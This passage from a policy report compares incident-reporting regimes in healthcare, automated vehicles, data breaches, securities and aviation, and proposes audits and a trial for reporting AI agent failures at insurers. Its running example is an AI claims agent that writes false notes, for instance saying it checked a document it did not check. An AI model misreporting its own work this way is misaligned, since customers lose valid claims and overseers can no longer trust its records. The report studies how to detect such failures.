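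Hospitals followed the federal rule more often than the state rules. HHS OIG found that they had reported four of nine infections to a federal tracking system, but only one of eight events to the states. Medicare, the public insurance programme, can cut payments by 1% to hospitals that don't routinely report these infections, which may partly explain the difference. Two of the seven events that hospitals did not report to the states contributed to patients' deaths. Staff sometimes misread the reporting criteria or could not say whether they had reported an event.

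Outsiders heard of only 12 of the 266 events through these channels. If the hospitals had followed every rule for the events they recorded, outsiders would have heard of 22. Better recording could have revealed many more, which supports the earlier conclusion that rules requiring reporting must also require checking.

### Automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order to more than 100 carmakers and operators of automated vehicles. It required them to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system had been in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. Crashes with driver assistance had to be reported only if they were serious, for example if someone went to hospital or an airbag inflated. Companies had one day to report serious crashes until NHTSA extended this to five days in June 2025. Fines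 can exceed $27,000 a day for each violation.

This trigger requires much less judgement than the one for hospitals, because it depends on whether the software was on, not on whether it caused the crash. Under a similar rule, the insurer would have to report every wrongly closed claim that its agent had handled, without first working out whether a bad upload was to blame.

But a company can only report crashes it knows about, and its knowledge depends heavily on telemetry. In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla, whose cars send it crash data wirelessly, reported 273 of them. Honda reported 90 and said it relied on customers' unverified statements about whether the system had been on. NHTSA warned against comparing the companies, because those with better data find more crashes. The figures also aren't adjusted for the number of cars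 or the distance they drove.

Even Tesla's telemetry has large gaps. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it said the company received data mainly on crashes in which airbags or similar devices had gone off. Airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can also stop the data from arriving. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

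A company can also report a crash but leave out the worst part. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

The car's video showed what had happened, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. A retailer doesn't need a permit to use an AI agent, so a regulator couldn't threaten to suspend one.

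The reporting duty helped in one respect, since the order required a written account and prosecutors could charge Cruise with giving a false one. But they also had the video to check it against. If an AI agent falsely reports that it checked a document, the insurer might repeat the mistake in good faith in its written account, and a regulator without the transcript could not tell that the account was wrong.

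### Data breaches and the one that Uber hid

All 50 US states require companies to notify people of certain data breaches, and many also require a report to a state authority. In the EU and Britain, the largest companies can face fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover if they miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach to the data protection authority.

Britain allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because most organisations there could choose whether to report data breaches until May 2018, when reporting became compulsory. The British data protection authority received 3,311 reports in the year to March 2018 and 13,840 in the following year. Publicity about the new law and fear of its fines probably both contributed to the increase. Some organisations also reported events that they did not have to. In September 2018 an official said that such events accounted for about a third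 of the 500 or so weekly calls to the authority's breach line.

So a duty to report can greatly increase the number of reports. But nobody knows what share of all breaches the 13,840 represented, because nobody had searched a sample of organisations for unreported breaches.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, shows how a serious breach can stay hidden even under clear rules. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of its customers and drivers, including about 600,000 US drivers' licence numbers. Its security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned of the theft ten days after testifying to the Federal Trade Commission about an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

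Uber kept the breach secret for a year, until its new chief executive disclosed it in November 2017 after an internal investigation. The company paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to probation.

The heavy penalties came only after Uber's new managers chose to disclose the breach. The outsiders who knew about it were the hackers, whom the company had paid to keep quiet. When an AI agent deletes customer records, even fewer outsiders have evidence, because there is no thief who might try to sell the data or boast about it.

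### Securities and critical infrastructure

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to publicly describe a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no deadline for the decision.

In the first year, only a few dozen of the several thousand companies covered by the rule filed such reports, and many of those said that they had not found, or did not expect, a material effect. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different part of the form for incidents that they had not judged material, because investors might misunderstand the filings. Some companies were reporting more than they had to, perhaps to be safe. Others may have decided that their incidents weren't material, but outsiders can't tell from the filings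 alone how many did.

The SEC punishes companies for misleading disclosures about hacks. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay about $7 million in total to settle claims, brought under older rules, that they had played down the effects of a well-known hack. Attackers can also expose a company that stays silent. In November 2023, before the new rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack.

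The SEC did not write the rule for ordinary AI failures, and even if it extended the rule to them, most would probably be too small to count as material.

A broader US reporting duty is taking much longer to come into force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in areas such as energy, finance and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations. It then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026, so there is no record to judge yet.

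The law's design is still interesting because it combines a duty to report with protection for companies that do. Courts cannot admit the reports as evidence, and regulators generally cannot punish a company based on its report alone. If a company does not report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Attorney General to sue. After a few years, the system should help show whether companies report more candidly when the law both compels and protects them.

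### NASA's confidential scheme for aviation

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend, and their airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. A warning about an AI system could easily fail to pass between two hospitals that use it.

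The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over the scheme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does not regulate airlines, which Wei and Heim say helped build trust. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all report. NASA's staff may phone them with questions. The staff then remove all identifying details and return the part of the form with the person's name as proof that they reported.

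This proof gives pilots limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, though it can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, a large number for a voluntary scheme, and has received more than two million in total. As with India's planned AI database, nobody can tell what share of errors these reports represent. An increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that an airline has encouraged its pilots to report. NASA warns readers that the reports are voluntary and that it has not verified most of them.

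The scheme also depends more than its reputation suggests on outside records of pilots' errors. A controller's radar may already have shown that a plane was at the wrong altitude, so the pilot has good reason to report the error before the FAA gets in touch. Immunity would be worth much less to pilots without the risk that the FAA would find out anyway.

Immunity encourages people in aviation to report voluntarily, but a claims handler who finds a false note from an insurer's AI has usually broken no rule and doesn't need it. The insurer might want immunity, but only if somebody else could discover the false note. Aviation also requires accidents to be reported, so its record doesn't show that a voluntary scheme could replace a duty to report.

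### The cases compared

The table separates hospitals' reports on devices from their reports on patient harm, because the rules and the checks differ.

| System | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Penalty or protection | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Hospitals to the FDA or the manufacturer | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Fines possible but enforcement weak; reports generally kept out of lawsuits | Manufacturers' reports, which the FDA did not match in the 1990s | About 3,200 reports a year, against 40,000 expected |
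| Patient harm, US | Hospitals to states and a federal infection system | Listed types of harm | Medicare can cut payments for some omissions | Occasional audits of patients' records | 5 of 15 recorded events reported |
| Automated vehicles, US | Carmakers and operators to NHTSA | A crash soon after the system was in use | Daily fines; operators can lose permits | Police, witnesses, video and telemetry | Probably good for serious crashes, with gaps for minor ones |
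| Data breaches, Britain | Organisations to the data authority | A breach likely to put people's rights at risk | Large fines | Hackers, or stolen data offered for sale | Reports rose fourfold; share of all breaches unknown |
| Cyber incidents, SEC | Listed companies to investors | The company decides that the incident is material | Fines for misleading investors | Attackers and the press | A few dozen companies in the first year |
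| Critical infrastructure, US | Companies to CISA | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | Subpoenas and lawsuits; reports protected | Attackers, in some cases | No record yet |
| Aviation, US | Individuals to NASA | None, as reporting is voluntary | Limited immunity | Radar and air traffic controllers | About 100,000 reports a year; share of all errors unknown |

### What goes with fuller reporting

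Seven systems are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since several tend to occur together. The reporting system for automated vehicles, for example, has a clear trigger, heavy fines and plenty of witnesses. Comparisons within a single system are more convincing, because more of the other conditions are the same.

The evidence is strongest for having an outside record of failures. Carmakers with good telemetry report more crashes than those that wait for customers to complain, and Cruise's omission of the dragging came to light because a camera had recorded it. Manufacturers' reports provided an outside record of deaths in hospitals, but the FDA did not use them to find hospitals that had not reported the same deaths. An outside record helps only if someone compares it with the companies' reports and the companies know this will happen.

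A clear trigger for reporting probably matters nearly as much. Hospital staff reported all the falls and hardly any of the catheter problems, although both occurred in the same hospitals, under the same managers and laws. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage reporting or produce large amounts of poor data. They recommend compulsory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest.

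The evidence fits their emphasis on narrow definitions well, but their emphasis on severity less well. Hospitals recorded only 2 of the 18 most serious events in the 2012 study, and in the later study they recorded severe harm no better than temporary harm. A fall without lasting injury is easier to recognise as reportable than a fatal infection. This supports basing an AI reporting duty on what the agent did rather than on how serious the harm was.

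Penalties seem to help when companies expect them to be enforced. British breach reports quadrupled when large fines became possible, while US hospitals largely ignored a reporting duty that the FDA did not enforce. But large penalties also give companies more reason to hide a failure, as Uber did, so they work best when discovery is likely.

The evidence on protecting people who report is the hardest to interpret. Pilots have immunity and send NASA a huge number of reports. Hospitals' reports about medical devices also had legal protection, but it achieved little. Pilots benefit personally from reporting, know about the scheme and see the lessons NASA publishes. Many hospital staff didn't know about the duty to report, and GAO found that hospitals received little information about what the FDA did with their reports. Protection probably needs both publicity and useful feedback to work.

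Who has to report may also matter. Device manufacturers must keep complaint files and assess each complaint to decide whether they must report it. A study of more than 4.4 million of their reports from September 2019 to December 2022 found that 13.6% were late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. The study can't show how many reports manufacturers never sent. Still, manufacturers have specialists for this work, while a ward nurse has to remember a rule that applies a few times a year. This is an argument for making vendors at least partly responsible for any required reporting of AI failures.

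Even fairly complete reporting has critics. In BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), researchers writing alongside the same study argue that improving device safety requires active surveillance, which means searching routine care data for problems instead of waiting for reports. The AI equivalent would be to search transcripts.

### What an AI failure in a back office has

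Almost none of these features currently apply to the insurer's false notes. No law specifically requires the insurer to report them, so there is no reporting trigger and no penalty for failing to report. The insurer could send a confidential account to a voluntary scheme if one accepted it, but it would have no special protection if a customer sued.

A legislature could fill most of the gaps by requiring a report when the agent behaves in certain ways, backing the requirement with fines, and giving the report legal protection. Enforcing such a law would be harder than drafting it, because the regulator would need an independent way to find out what the insurer had left out.

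A car crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but the insurer's wrong closure leaves a disappointed customer and a file that appears to be in order. The closest equivalent to a radar record is the provider's data. If the provider's software counted suspected false notes for each customer and a regulator could see the counts, the regulator could ask an insurer that reported none to explain the discrepancy. The monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 send the full alerts only to the customer, and they don't seem to cover false notes.

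Random checks are the main alternative. The supervisor can do them without the provider's help, and they work for open-weight models that an insurer runs on its own computers. The supervisor needs to do only enough checks to make companies take the risk of getting caught seriously. Suppose an insurer hides 100 false notes among 8,000 claims. If the supervisor checks 200 claims at random, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one false note. If it visits one insurer in ten each year, the insurer's overall chance of being caught that year is about 9%, which could be enough to deter it if the fine is large.

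### A trial that could settle it

An insurance supervisor could test these features directly. Suppose 120 insurers use AI agents to handle claims. The supervisor would assign them at random to four groups of 30 for six months:

- a duty to report false notes, with fines for leaving them out
- the same duty, plus advance warning that inspectors will check 500 files
- a voluntary, confidential scheme with protection from penalties
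- the same voluntary scheme, plus the advance warning.

At the end, inspectors would check 500 random files from every insurer, including those that had received no warning. If one file in 50 contained a false note, they would find about ten at each insurer and 1,200 in total. They would then count how many of these the insurers had already reported. Comparing the first two groups with the last two would show the effect of the duty to report. The effect of an outside check would show up in the comparison between insurers with and without a warning.

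If the warning raised the share of false notes that insurers reported from 10% to 30%, the trial would probably detect the change even in the worst case, in which each insurer reported either all of its false notes or none. Detecting a smaller effect would require more insurers. The inspectors should also collect internal records to separate false notes that nobody had noticed from those that the insurer had noticed but not reported. Otherwise, a duty to report could make insurers look less hard for failures without this being clear from the total number of reports.

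Reading the 60,000 files would be a lot of work, though software could do the first pass. Insurers might object to facing fines that their competitors don't. The supervisor could address this by rotating the groups every six months, so that each insurer spent the same time under every set of rules. But habits from one period could then carry over into the next.
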